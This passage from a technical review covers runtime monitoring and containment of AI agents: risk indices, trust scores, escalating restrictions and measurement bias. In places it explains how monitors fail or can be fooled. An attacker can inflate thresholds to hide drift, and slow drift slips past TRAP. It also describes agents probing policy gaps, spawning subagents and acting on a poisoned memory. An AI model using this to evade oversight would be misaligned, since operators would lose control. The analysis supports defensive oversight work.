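At request 300, the gap is more than 60% of the permitted maximum, but the index is still 0.760 because the other two margins are healthy. By request 500, the gap is 26 points, which is over the limit, yet the index is about 0.634. Positive values are healthy according to Marín and Chaudhary's guide to reading the index.

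RiskGate also fits a straight line to the latest 50 index values and forecasts when the index will reach zero. At request 300 the index is falling by 0.000624 per request, so the forecast is

0.760 / 0.000624 ≈ 1,219 more requests

The forecast therefore reaches zero at about request 1,519. However, the gap in block rates passes its limit near request 481, which is 181 requests after request 300, so the forecast overstates the time left by a factor of almost seven.

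Marín and Chaudhary call this forecast "conservative" because the average cannot reach zero until at least one margin has, so the time when the index crosses zero is an upper bound on the time of the first failure. The bound is correct, but it makes the forecast optimistic, since a cautious forecast of failure errs towards an early date.

The index could not reach zero through this failure alone, because RiskGate limits each margin to a minimum of −1 when it calculates the average. If the fairness margin fell to −1 and the other two stayed where they were, the index would be about 0.35. RiskGate's index-based rule for tightening controls applies only below 0.3, so no amount of discrimination against the minority group would trigger that rule by itself.

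Marín and Chaudhary also check each margin separately. RiskGate classes each margin as interior, boundary or exterior, and gives the system as a whole the worst class that any margin received. A healthy drift margin can therefore no longer compensate for a failing fairness margin. At request 300, RiskGate also identifies fairness as the margin closest to its limit.

How much warning this gives depends on where the boundary zone begins. For fairness, it begins at a margin of 0.05, which the trace reaches near request 457, about 24 requests before the limit. On average, only about three of the applicants in those 24 requests would belong to the minority group. If the zone began at 0.3, as it does for drift, the warning would come near request 337. Marín and Chaudhary also suggest fitting a separate trend line to each margin. In this trace, a line fitted to the fairness margin would correctly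 predict at request 300 that 181 requests remained before the limit.

A real operator would have a harder time because the trace calculates the index from the exact current block rates, which an operator would have to estimate. By request 408 the agent is blocking 33% of minority applicants, but its average since the start is only 22.6%. Marín and Chaudhary use this average to calculate that an ordinary significance test would reach the 5% level at that point. If an operator also calculated the fairness margin from averages since the start, the gap at request 500 would be 13 points instead of 26, and the margin would still be a comfortable 0.48. Using only recent applications would reduce this lag, but the latest 50 would include about six from the minority group, too few to estimate a block rate with any precision.

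### A belief about where the risk comes from

An index can show that risk has risen without showing why. CENTRY, proposed by Banerjee and Raju, is designed to infer the source. It treats the monitored system as a black box and estimates four hidden states. One changes quickly and describes the current interaction. The other three change slowly and describe the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. For each state, CENTRY stores the mean and variance of a normal distribution, which represent its best estimate and the uncertainty around it.

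The belief changes with every interaction:

1. CENTRY predicts the next interaction from its current belief.
2. It compares the prediction with what happened. Surprise is −ln(p), where p is the probability it had given to that interaction.
3. It revises its belief about all four states, whether or not the interaction was surprising.
4. It converts each slow state into a risk rating between 0 and 1.
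5. It compares each rating with a limit and selects an action for any component above its limit.
6. It updates its own model, then projects the belief forward to allow for the effect of the action and the passage of time. The result is the starting point for the next prediction.

Banerjee and Raju work through an example with invented numbers. A clinician asks an assistant about taking two medicines together, and the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. The assistant usually cites sources or recommends a review, so CENTRY had assigned a probability of only 4% to a confident answer without either. The surprise is −ln(0.04) = 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5 for further investigation.

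In CENTRY's example, the revised probability distribution for the data-risk state has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The rating is defined as the probability that the state is above zero. Zero is two standard deviations below the mean, so the rating is 0.977, far above the limit of 0.3. The ratings for hardware and the model are 0.011 and 0.036, both within their limits of 0.2. The regulation step therefore changes only the data. It disables a document source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

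To project the belief forward, CENTRY uses an assumed rule for how the state behaves under the new restrictions:

new state = 0.3 × old state − 0.55 + random noise

The mean becomes 0.3 × 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.40, and the forecast rating falls to 0.02. This forecast comes before the assistant has answered another question and depends on the assumption that the restrictions work.

The attribution to data is the weakest point, because editing the prompt to request shorter answers could produce the same terse, unsourced reply. CENTRY learns which causes go with which behaviour from a database of past cases backed by evidence such as controlled experiments, incident investigations and audits. Banerjee and Raju would add a new case to the training examples only after later evidence supports its explanation, so that CENTRY doesn't learn from its own guesses.

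One of their theorems gives a number of observations that is enough to tell two possible causes apart:

n ≥ (8 / s²) × ln(7 / δ)

Here s is how far the change shifts a single observation, measured in standard deviations of its noise, and δ is the permitted chance of failing to identify the cause. With δ = 5%, a shift of one standard deviation requires 40 observations, and a shift of 0.2 requires about 990. By this formula, one observation is enough only if the shift exceeds six standard deviations. The formula may overstate the data needed, but it also assumes that observations are independent and that the causes have separable effects. It suggests that an operator should rarely blame one component because of a single answer, as happens in the medication example.

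Banerjee and Raju also prove that CENTRY can keep all three risks within their limits with a chosen probability over a fixed period. The proof requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities. To keep the total chance of a violation over ten steps below 5%, with that 5% divided equally, each component's chance at each step must be below 0.17%. An operator would need a great deal of data to check an estimate that small.

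CENTRY has not been tested on any AI system, so its value for now lies in how it represents risk. Unlike a single index, it distinguishes a high rating with high uncertainty from a moderate rating backed by plenty of evidence. It also checks each component against its own limit, so that spare room in one cannot hide an excess in another. Its ratings are not broken down by demographic group, so it would not show the problem in the lending trace unless it were extended.

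### Failures that spread between agents

An agent's risk can rise without any change in its own behaviour if it relies on another agent that has gone wrong. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj represent these relationships as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output or calls it as a tool. If an agent fails its behavioural test, every agent reachable from it along the arrows is blocked.

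They also calculate how deeply each agent is caught up in the failure:

score with penalties = own score + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

In their simulation of 17 financial agents, the trade execution agent fails. The table shows five of the 17.

| Agent | Own score | Upstream problems | Score with penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade execution | 35.2 | None | 35.2 | Failed |
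| Position limit monitor | 20.0 | 1 failed | 35.0 | Blocked |
| Limit-breach alerts | 16.4 | 1 failed, 1 blocked | 36.4 | Blocked |
| Report formatter | 4.8 | 1 failed, 2 blocked | 29.8 | Blocked |
| Market data | 18.0 | None | 18.0 | Validated |

The single failure blocks six downstream agents. The other ten keep running, including three in the top tier. The number of blocked agents follows from the graph that Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj drew, so the simulation confirms that the algorithm works as designed but does not show how far real failures spread.

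The report formatter's score rises from 4.8 to 29.8, which would put it in the top tier if the score determined the tier. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj use the penalties only to describe severity, so the formatter stays in the lowest tier, and a failed agent upstream is enough to block it. If the score determined these outcomes, the choice of 15 and 5 as penalties would decide which agents could run.

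The blocking rule treats every dependency alike. It blocks an agent that copies one date from a failed agent's output just as it blocks one that trades on the failed agent's recommendations. Two of the blocked agents in the table are safeguards, so the operator would need another way to watch position limits while they are offline.

False alarms also spread to downstream agents. Suppose each agent has an independent 1% chance per month of wrongly failing its test. An agent with five others upstream would then be out of service at some point in about 6% of months, since 1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.059. Long chains of agents therefore need stricter control of false alarms than a single agent does.

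The graph also has to be complete. If two agents share a document store that isn't in the graph, a corrupted file can pass between them without following an arrow. The method also requires a graph without loops, so if two agents pass work back and forth, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj treat each round as a separate copy of the agents, up to a fixed number of rounds.

If the document verification agent in Quadri's example misbehaved, KYA would record the event against the triage agent that assigned the work. The graph method would block the triage agent if the verification agent failed its test. Recording suits a minor or uncertain fault, while blocking makes more sense when the downstream agent cannot do its job safely without the failed one.

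### Letting old assessments expire

A risk profile can also become unreliable because nobody has checked it for a long time. One remedy is to let the influence of an assessment decay exponentially:

current score = default + (assessed score − default) × e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the assessment, and λ is ln 2 divided by the half-life, which is the time the assessment takes to lose half its influence. The default is the score the operator would give a similar system that had never been assessed. If the assessed score is 0.2, the default is 0.8 and the half-life is 90 days, the score rises to 0.50 after 90 days, 0.65 after 180 days and 0.76 after a year.

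The default a score decays towards matters more than the exact half-life. If the score decayed towards zero, a system would look safer the longer its operator neglected it. Decay towards zero is more reasonable for past violations, provided the agent has kept working without further violations. An agent switched off for six months has not shown that it has improved, so the operator should measure the age of violations in requests rather than days. When RiskGate learns which drift thresholds work best, it similarly reduces the weight of all earlier results by 0.1% at every step.

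CENTRY's projection step also includes exponential decay. In the medication example, each step keeps 30% of the old state and pulls the belief towards a long-run mean of about −0.79, well on the safe side of zero. If the same rule applied for a second step with no new observations, the risk rating would fall from 0.02 to about 0.0002. The operator would become more confident that the assistant was safe because of the assumed rule alone, so an operator using such a model would need to check the rule against real outcomes.

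Smooth decay does not capture sudden changes well. A new model version can immediately make an assessment useless, so Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj discard an agent's reasoning baseline and require a full validation whenever the provider changes the underlying model. Even without a new model, the real advisory chatbot's hallucination rate more than doubled in six weeks. Over the same period, the formula with a 90-day half-life would have raised a score of 0.2 to about 0.37, whether or not the chatbot had changed.

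## Tightening requirements and relaxing them again

When the risk profile shows a higher risk, the operator has to decide what the system may still do, and later whether to lift any restrictions. A drift signal can justify a temporary restriction before anyone knows the cause, but lifting it requires some reason to think the cause has gone.

### From closer monitoring to shutdown

The table lists the main ways to tighten governance requirements, roughly from mild to severe.

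| Requirement | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More logging | Records more of what the system does | Prevents nothing by itself |
| Sampled review | People check a share of the outputs | Most faulty outputs still get through |
| Human approval | A person must accept an action before it happens | Reviewers may start to approve without looking |
| Fewer tools or lower limits | Removes the most dangerous actions or caps their size | Also blocks legitimate work |
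| Isolation | The system runs with simulated tools | Someone else has to do the real work |
| Shutdown | The system stops | Can leave tasks half finished |

MI9, the agent framework by Wang and colleagues, has four levels of containment:

1. State-preserving monitoring: the agent keeps working, while MI9 records more events and asks a person to approve high-risk decisions.
2. Planning intervention: the agent can finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goal until someone has reviewed it.
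3. Tool restriction: the agent loses some categories of tool, or gets safer versions such as read-only access.
4. Execution isolation: the agent moves to a controlled environment, where its tool calls return realistic answers but have no outside effect.

MI9 terminates an agent only if these levels fail to contain a critical violation, because an abrupt stop can do harm. A trading agent that stops halfway through its work may leave positions without the offsetting trades that limit losses. Stopping an agent that oversees risk could leave a trading desk unsupervised. A sudden stop can also corrupt an agent's stored state. The operator therefore needs a plan for unfinished work before an alarm occurs. The plan should also cover subagents, which could otherwise keep using permissions that the restricted agent passed on to them.

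Wang and colleagues give sample thresholds for an investment bank. A trading agent in the top tier gets closer monitoring if it deviates from its strategy by more than two standard deviations. It loses tools if it accesses an unauthorised instrument, and goes into isolation if a position exceeds 150% of its limit. The first threshold makes more sense for averages over many trades than for single trades, where about 5% of an unchanged agent's trades would cross it if they followed a normal distribution.

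*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also proposes narrowing an agent's scope, lowering its limits or requiring more approvals when its behaviour deteriorates, even if the model and its tools have not changed. The paper did not test this part of its design.

The order of restrictions should depend partly on which actions the operator can undo. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that recovery depends on what an agent did between the start of the drift and its discovery. In the earlier CUSUM example, about 1,450 requests passed before the alarm. At the new violation rate of 4%, they would contain about 58 violations, 29 more than at the old rate. If those violations are bad drafts, the operator can correct them, but if they are payments to criminals, the money may be gone.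 The operator should therefore limit irreversible actions before any alarm, and withdraw permission for them first after one.

### One agent from alarm to release

Wang and colleagues' trading agent can illustrate the whole sequence, though the amounts and the release steps below are hypothetical. The agent's average position is $400,000 and its limit is $1 million. Over several windows the average rises to $650,000, while the stated goal remains "portfolio optimization". The operator starts logging the agent's plans in more detail and requires approval for any position above $600,000.

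Two days later, the agent starts creating subagents at three times its normal rate. In one of MI9's examples, this triggers tool restriction for a top-tier trading agent, which loses write access to its trading tools and continues in simulation. The operator first hands the open positions to a human trader to keep them hedged.

An investigator then finds a false note in the agent's memory that overstates the client's appetite for risk. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into summaries, plans or the memories of its subagents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, warns that a record of successful containment doesn't show that anyone corrected these copies, or that the failure won't recur once the agent resumes adapting.

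A restart may not be enough either. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tried six remedies for behavioural drift, and none eliminated it. A hard reset reduced measured drift by 33.4%, and the best remedy, a hybrid method, reduced it by 47.2%, though each was tried only nine times, too few to rank them with confidence. Rath's simulation produced a larger reduction of 81.5% with three remedies combined. Marín and Chaudhary repeat that figure, but it depends on how the simulation models drift and repair.

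The operator therefore has to test the repaired agent. If it makes n independent simulated trades without a violation, the operator can be 95% confident that its violation rate on such trades is below about 3/n. At this confidence level, 100 trades without a violation rule out rates above roughly 3%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%. The trades should cover different situations, because an agent that has drifted can return to normal for a while and then drift again.

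Simulated trades can't reproduce every live condition, so the operator restores authority in stages. The agent might first trade up to $200,000 with approval for each trade, then up to $600,000 without approval, and finally up to the old limit. The operator collects a full window of results at each stage before moving to the next. The lower limits also reduce the loss if the fault returns during an early stage.

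### Automatic control that can only tighten

The Autopilot, the automatic controller in Marín and Chaudhary's monitoring system RiskGate, cannot restore an agent's authority. It can only keep the current alarm thresholds, tighten them or stop the agent. It tightens them if the Viability Index falls below 0.3, if the forecast time to failure is too short, or if any margin has passed its limit. It stops the agent if the system is at its limit and the relevant threshold is already at its minimum.

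Marín and Chaudhary argue that the controller should never raise thresholds, because an attacker could otherwise use it to hide drift. If the KL divergence is 0.080 bits and the threshold is 0.085, RiskGate's drift margin is only 0.06. An attacker who tricked the controller into doubling the threshold to 0.170 would raise the margin to 0.53, and the agent would look healthy although its behaviour had not changed.

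They also argue that over-restriction is "costly but reversible", whereas the harm from too little restriction may be permanent. A bank can release a wrongly blocked payment after a review, but it may never recover stolen money. This argument is weaker when the delay itself causes harm, as with an unhedged position or an urgent medical authorisation.

The harms of over-restriction can also build up. Suppose a controller lowers the drift threshold by a fifth after every alarm. For windows of 200 calls to three tools, a threshold of 0.038 bits gives false alarms in 0.5% of windows. After one cut the rate is 1.4%, and after two it is 3.4%. Each unnecessary cut makes another more likely, so people need to review the thresholds regularly.

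A stricter threshold may not address the fault. In RiskGate's lending example, the agent was blocking too many applicants from a minority group, and blocking more requests would not help them. The Autopilot responds at request 300 by changing the penalties that guide RiskGate's threshold learning. Marín and Chaudhary assume this stops the gap from widening, but they don't demonstrate it.

People can relax RiskGate's thresholds, and so can its threshold-learning algorithm, which tries several candidate thresholds and favours those with the best results. The tighten-only guarantee therefore covers the Autopilot but not the whole system. The algorithm's penalties also favour looser thresholds, since it deducts 2 points for a false alarm and 1 for a missed anomaly. Marín and Chaudhary call this weighting conservative, but it fits badly with their view that missed fraud costs far more than a blocked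 legitimate transaction.

*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) offers a compromise for agents that turn repeated tasks into learned routines. A drift detector can divert requests from a routine without human approval. People decide in advance which kinds of task may have routines and how much traffic these may handle without review. Within those limits, routines can gain autonomy automatically. An attacker could still manipulate this process, but the limits restrict what they could gain.

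### Trust that falls quickly and recovers slowly

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that restores some authority automatically. It checks every tool call and gives each approved call a short-lived permission. In the paper's banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, so a new restriction takes effect almost immediately.

Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. The score changes after every outcome:

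after an anomaly: new trust = 0.7 × old trust

after a normal outcome: new trust = old trust + 0.01 × (1 − old trust)

Three anomalies in a row reduce trust from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write authority after the second and goes into a sandbox, an isolated environment, after the third.

Recovery is much slower because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the trust score and 1. After two anomalies the gap is 0.608, and the agent needs 111 normal outcomes to bring its trust score back to 0.8. After one anomaly it needs 79. Even 111 consecutive normal outcomes are limited evidence of recovery, because they rule out only anomaly rates above about 2.7% with 95% confidence, and the requests may all have been easy.

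AGENTCAP also counts its own refusals as anomalies. This penalises an agent that keeps probing for gaps in the policy, but it can also penalise harmless retries. In the banking policy, sending money requires a trust score of at least 0.8. An agent with one recent anomaly has a score of 0.56, so AGENTCAP would refuse a legitimate payment and lower the score to 0.392. A second attempt would lower it to 0.274 and put the agent in the sandbox. Suresh and Gao don't describe how an agent leaves the sandbox.

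The trust score responds to lasting changes in the anomaly rate as well as to sudden bursts. Ignoring the sandbox, average trust would settle at about 0.77 if anomalies occurred at random in 1% of outcomes, 0.62 at 2%, and 0.39 at 5%. The score is therefore a simple drift signal, but an agent with a constant 1% anomaly rate would often be unable to send payments, and a chance cluster of anomalies would eventually send it to the sandbox.

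Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings of the trust rules. The agent went into the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, and AGENTCAP approved the one legitimate request in each trial. They also ran AGENTCAP on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. These results combine all of AGENTCAP's checks, so they don't show how much the trust score contributed.

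### Withdrawing authority at once

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a rule called TRAP, which withdraws authority immediately and returns it one step at a time. TRAP combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Readiness corresponds to six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. TRAP changes an agent's level as follows:

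- If readiness falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new readiness, unless its level is already lower.
- If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level for three intervals in a row, the agent gains one level.
- Otherwise the level stays the same.

An agent with a trust of 0.70, a stability of 0.75 and a risk of 0.20 has a readiness of 0.535, which corresponds to level 3. If trust suddenly falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.60 and risk rises to 0.70, readiness falls to 0.24 and the agent drops to level 1. To reach level 2, it needs a readiness of at least 0.40 for three intervals. To return to level 3, it then needs at least 0.55 for three more. If the measures only return to their original values, readiness will be 0.535 and the agent will stay at level 2.

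Two agents in the same condition can have different levels of authority because of their histories. Shihab and colleagues found cases where such agents were three levels apart. Some memory of past failures is useful, but an operator can't treat an agent's authority level as a summary of its current behaviour.

They compared TRAP with four other policies on 100 simulated traces. A static policy never changed the agent's level. Two policies applied TRAP's rule to trust alone or risk alone. A symmetric policy required three intervals of evidence to lower the level as well as to raise it. Each trace had 100 intervals, with a sudden deterioration at interval 40 and a recovery starting at interval 60.

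| Policy | Intervals before first restriction | Intervals from start of recovery to first increase | Increases granted during deterioration | Later increases granted while trust was below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 0 | 15.1 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| Risk only | 0 | 2.3 | 24.1% | 79.5% |
| Symmetric | 2 | 17.1 | 0% | 48.0% |
| TRAP | 0 | 10.7 | 0% | 55.5% |

TRAP restricts the agent two intervals earlier than the symmetric policy because its rules require only a single large drop, while the symmetric policy's rules require three observations. TRAP's faster recovery is harder to interpret. The symmetric policy lowers a level only when readiness is more than 0.05 below it, so it can leave an agent one level higher than TRAP does. TRAP's first increase may then only return the agent to a level it kept under the symmetric policy. This would explain why TRAP raised the level earlier on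 34 of the 99 comparable traces and at the same time on the other 65.

TRAP also granted more of its later increases while trust was below 0.60, a threshold the researchers chose for the evaluation. Readiness can rise because risk has fallen, even if trust is still low. An operator who considers trust essential should set a separate minimum for it.

TRAP's worst weakness is gradual drift. If readiness falls from 0.535 to 0.24 in 20 equal steps, each drop is about 0.015. No drop exceeds 0.10, so the agent keeps level 3. Shihab and colleagues tested this by spreading the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The table shows how many of the 20 intervals before recovery the agent spent with more authority than its readiness supported.

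| Policy | Sudden | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Symmetric | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TRAP | 0.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |

When the deterioration was gradual, TRAP did about as badly as a policy that never restricted anything. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that responds to low readiness however slowly it developed, but did not test one. A CUSUM on the underlying violations could serve as this trigger.

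The study involved no real agent. The researchers generated the trust, stability and risk values, and gave the six levels no actual permissions. The experiment is good evidence of how the rule behaves, but it can't show whether the rule prevents harm.

### Quarantine and requalification

Dussert applies a similar cycle to whole models in GOVLLM, the open-source compliance monitor. A new model starts in a test zone, where LLM judges score its answers to a synthetic benchmark. If the model meets the thresholds, a person must approve it before it enters production. GOVLLM continues to score the model's answers in production and automatically quarantines the model if the score falls below the operator's threshold. The model stays in quarantine until it has gone through a diagnostic re-evaluation.

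Quarantine is less disruptive for GOVLLM than it would be for a trading agent halfway through a task, because GOVLLM can send new requests to another approved model. GOVLLM also sets a minimum score for each criterion, so a model with an excellent average but a poor privacy score receives no requests for uses that require better privacy scores.

One of GOVLLM's options for choosing between eligible models gives credit for improvement:

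routing score = α × current score + (1 − α) × recent change

Suppose α is 0.5. A model that has stayed at 0.90 gets a routing score of 0.45. A model that has just recovered from 0.60 to 0.80 gets 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so it receives the request. This rule could favour a model because it recently failed. Starting a recovered model on a small, fixed share of the traffic would be safer.

Dussert implemented the drift detection and this routing rule but did not validate either on production data. Small judges like the ones Dussert tested are unreliable, so a judge's mistakes could easily cause a quarantine. Before removing a model, an operator should check a sample of its low-scoring answers by hand.

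### What MI9's evaluation measured

Wang and colleagues report very high detection rates for MI9. They compared it with two existing tools, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each paired with the policy engine Open Policy Agent.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Violations with an earlier warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
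| Violation attempts blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

The evaluation used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of them harmless. Language models wrote the scenarios and the governance logs, and a language model calculated the results, so the figures depend on how realistically the models portrayed the agents and the monitoring systems. The comparison favours MI9's approach because the other two systems did not receive events such as goal changes and memory reads. Even under these conditions, MI9 failed to block about 42% of violation attempts.

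The paper gives MI9's "false positive rate" as 0.0121%, but defines it as the share of detections that were false. The usual definition is the share of harmless cases that trigger a detection. If a monitor makes 9,999 correct detections and one false one, its rate under the paper's definition is 0.01%, whether it examined ten harmless cases or ten thousand. An operator therefore can't learn from the figure how often MI9 would restrict an agent that had done nothing wrong.

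None of the results measures drift detection separately. The 671 harmful scenarios include 149 prompt injections, 148 attempts to extract information from models, and 111 cases of data poisoning, but none of the attack categories is behavioural drift. Wang and colleagues did not run MI9 with its drift detector switched off, which would have shown how much the detector adds. They also did not test whether their containment levels reduce harm after a drift alarm, or when an operator can safely remove them.

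### Results from live use

Some evidence about human approval does come from live use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of the coding agent stop paying close attention to its repeated requests for permission. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so users no longer have to approve each step. Anthropic made this mode the default for several plans in August 2026.

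Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode's classifier matched or outperformed human approval in internal attack tests, outside penetration tests and an analysis of real sessions. In one test, people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode caught it 89% of the time. In production, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This difference may partly reflect people choosing the two modes for different kinds of task. Still, the results suggest that asking for approval more often can be a weak response to drift. Requiring approval only for rare, high-risk actions should help reviewers stay attentive.

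People also relax requirements without a formal rule. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often, especially during complex tasks. They had moved from checking every action to watching for problems, which may be a sensible use of their attention. However, users' confidence comes from past sessions, and a new model version or a changed prompt can suddenly make that experience out of date.

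## How controls and baseline updates distort later measurements

After tightening a requirement, an operator usually checks the next few weeks of data to see whether it worked. But the tighter requirement changes which requests the system answers, which outcomes occur and what reviewers see. The numbers can therefore improve or get worse even if the system behaves as before.

### Blocking changes the sample

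Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests a day. It fails on 10% of the 100 risky ones and 1% of the 900 ordinary ones, for a total of 19 failures and an overall failure rate of 1.9%. The operator then blocks the risky class. The chatbot now fails on nine of 900 requests, and its failure rate drops to 1.0%. The block has reduced harm, but the chatbot's behaviour is unchanged, and lifting the block would return the rate to 1.9%.

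The lower rate can also hide new drift. If the failure rate on ordinary requests later almost doubled, from 1% to 1.9%, the overall rate would only return to its usual level.

Measuring each type of request separately prevents both mistakes, as long as each type keeps the same kind of content. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated, and customers may also respond to a refusal by asking for something else. If half of the blocked requests came back and the system filed them as ordinary, the ordinary class would have 14 failures in 950 requests, and its failure rate would appear to rise to 1.5%.

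Blocking a class of requests also leaves no answers to score. The operator can have the chatbot draft answers to a sample of blocked requests and score the drafts without sending them. Similarly, an agent can attempt blocked tasks with simulated tools. If the failure rate in these trials falls from 10% to 2%, the operator has a reason to consider lifting the block. A fixed set of test prompts also works, as long as the prompts bypass the block.

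Blocking can also lower a drift signal. Marín and Chaudhary expect this in RiskGate, where a stricter threshold leads to more blocks, which pull the agent's recorded behaviour back towards the baseline. The earlier agent had a baseline of 70% balance checks, 20% transfers and 10% account changes, and drifted to 110, 60 and 30 calls in a window of 200. If a monitor blocked 29 of the transfers and 14 of the account changes and counted only the remaining calls, the mix would return to 70%, 20% and 10%. The agent would still be attempting 50% more transfers than at baseline, so the operator should calculate drift from attempted calls.

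### Predictions that prevent their own outcomes

An effective control can make a good model look worse. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust the model arrange follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. Some of those patients then stay well, so the model's predictions for them look like false alarms.

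For example, suppose the model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would return without follow-up, and an appointment halves each patient's risk. If clinicians arrange appointments for 20 of the 100, about 27 patients return. If they come to trust the model and arrange appointments for 80, only about 18 do. The share of correct warnings falls by a third because clinicians are making better use of the same model. Clinicians may also consult the model only about difficult cases, which Feng and colleagues list as another source of bias.

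Randomly assigning some patients to each form of care would remove much of this bias. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out sets, groups of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts, but notes that they are difficult to implement. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests repeating an intervention test at regular intervals because the effect of predictions on outcomes can change over time. An operator could randomly waive a minor control, such as an extra confirmation step, but should not waive a block on payments to suspected criminals.

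Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting a new rule in flag-only mode. The rule scores each action and logs the result but blocks nothing, so the operator can see what it would block before it affects the data.

### Moving baselines and slow drift

A monitor can compare new data with a fixed reference set or with the data that came just before. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, uses a moving reference on one dataset and a fixed one on another. The choice matters most when behaviour changes slowly.

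Suppose a system handles 10,000 requests a week and its violation rate rises steadily from 2% to 4% over 20 weeks. The operator calculates a z-score, the difference between two weekly rates divided by its standard error, and raises an alarm if the z-score exceeds 3. The table gives the average z-scores.

| Week | Violation rate | Compared with previous week | Compared with original week |
|---|---|---|---|
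| 1 | 2.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 2.7% | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 3.2% | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 4.0% | 0.4 | 8.3 |

With the original baseline, the alarm typically comes at about week 7, after 280 more violations than the old rate would have produced. With weekly comparisons, the chance of any alarm during the 20 weeks is only about one in ten, and by the end of that period there have been 2,100 extra violations.

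Longer windows help: comparing weeks 5 to 8 with weeks 1 to 4 gives an average z-score of about 3.7. If the drift were a quarter as fast, the same comparison would give only about 1. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) points out that longer windows may also miss rapid drift.

Model updates can gradually reduce quality even when each version is almost as good as the one before. Researchers who test new drugs call this pattern bio-creep: after several rounds, the newest drug is clearly worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for software that classifies patients. They measured sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients the software classifies correctly. They considered an update acceptable if neither measure was more than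 five percentage points worse than the reference version's and at least one was better.

In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two measures alternating between updates. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version consistently allowed quality to decline, and the final version was significantly worse than the first on both measures. Two policies that required each update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version kept the decline under control.

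### Replacing a stale baseline

A permanent baseline has the opposite problem, because it can become too easy to beat. In another simulation by Feng, Emerson and Simon, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that compared updates only with the original version approved versions that were much worse than the one in use, and it performed about as badly as approving everything.

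A stale baseline can also cause a permanent alarm. If a bank launches a new payment service and transfers legitimately rise from 20% to 30% of its agent's calls, nearly every large window of calls will differ from the old baseline. The alarm will then stay on, so it cannot signal the next change.

Under one policy in the study, a new version can replace the benchmark only if it is already approved and is superior to the old one. This rule suits measures such as accuracy, but one mix of tool calls is not inherently better than another, so somebody has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

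Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj set four conditions for certifying a baseline of an agent's reasoning:

- The test prompts cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and adversarial inputs.
- The samples don't vary by more than a set limit.
- There are enough samples for the agent's risk tier.
- People have judged at least 10% of the samples to be acceptable reasoning.

For a top-tier agent with the minimum of 500 samples, the last condition requires reviewing 50 of them. If reviewers find no faults in 50 randomly chosen samples, they can rule out a fault rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, but rarer faults could still become part of the baseline.

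The operator should also keep every old baseline and measure the total change since the first one, because 20 small changes can each look acceptable but add up to a large one. The new baseline should not come from a period when temporary controls were in force. Suppose the chatbot's operator used the 1.0% failure rate measured during the block as the baseline and later lifted the block. The return to 1.9% would look like severe drift, with a z-score of about 5 for two samples of 10,000 requests.

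### Thresholds that reinforce themselves

Controls can also affect the thresholds that trigger them. Marín and Chaudhary describe a feedback loop that could harm groups for which the monitor has little data. Sparse data leads to stricter thresholds, which cause more blocks. The blocks add to the group's record of anomalies, which reinforces the strict thresholds.

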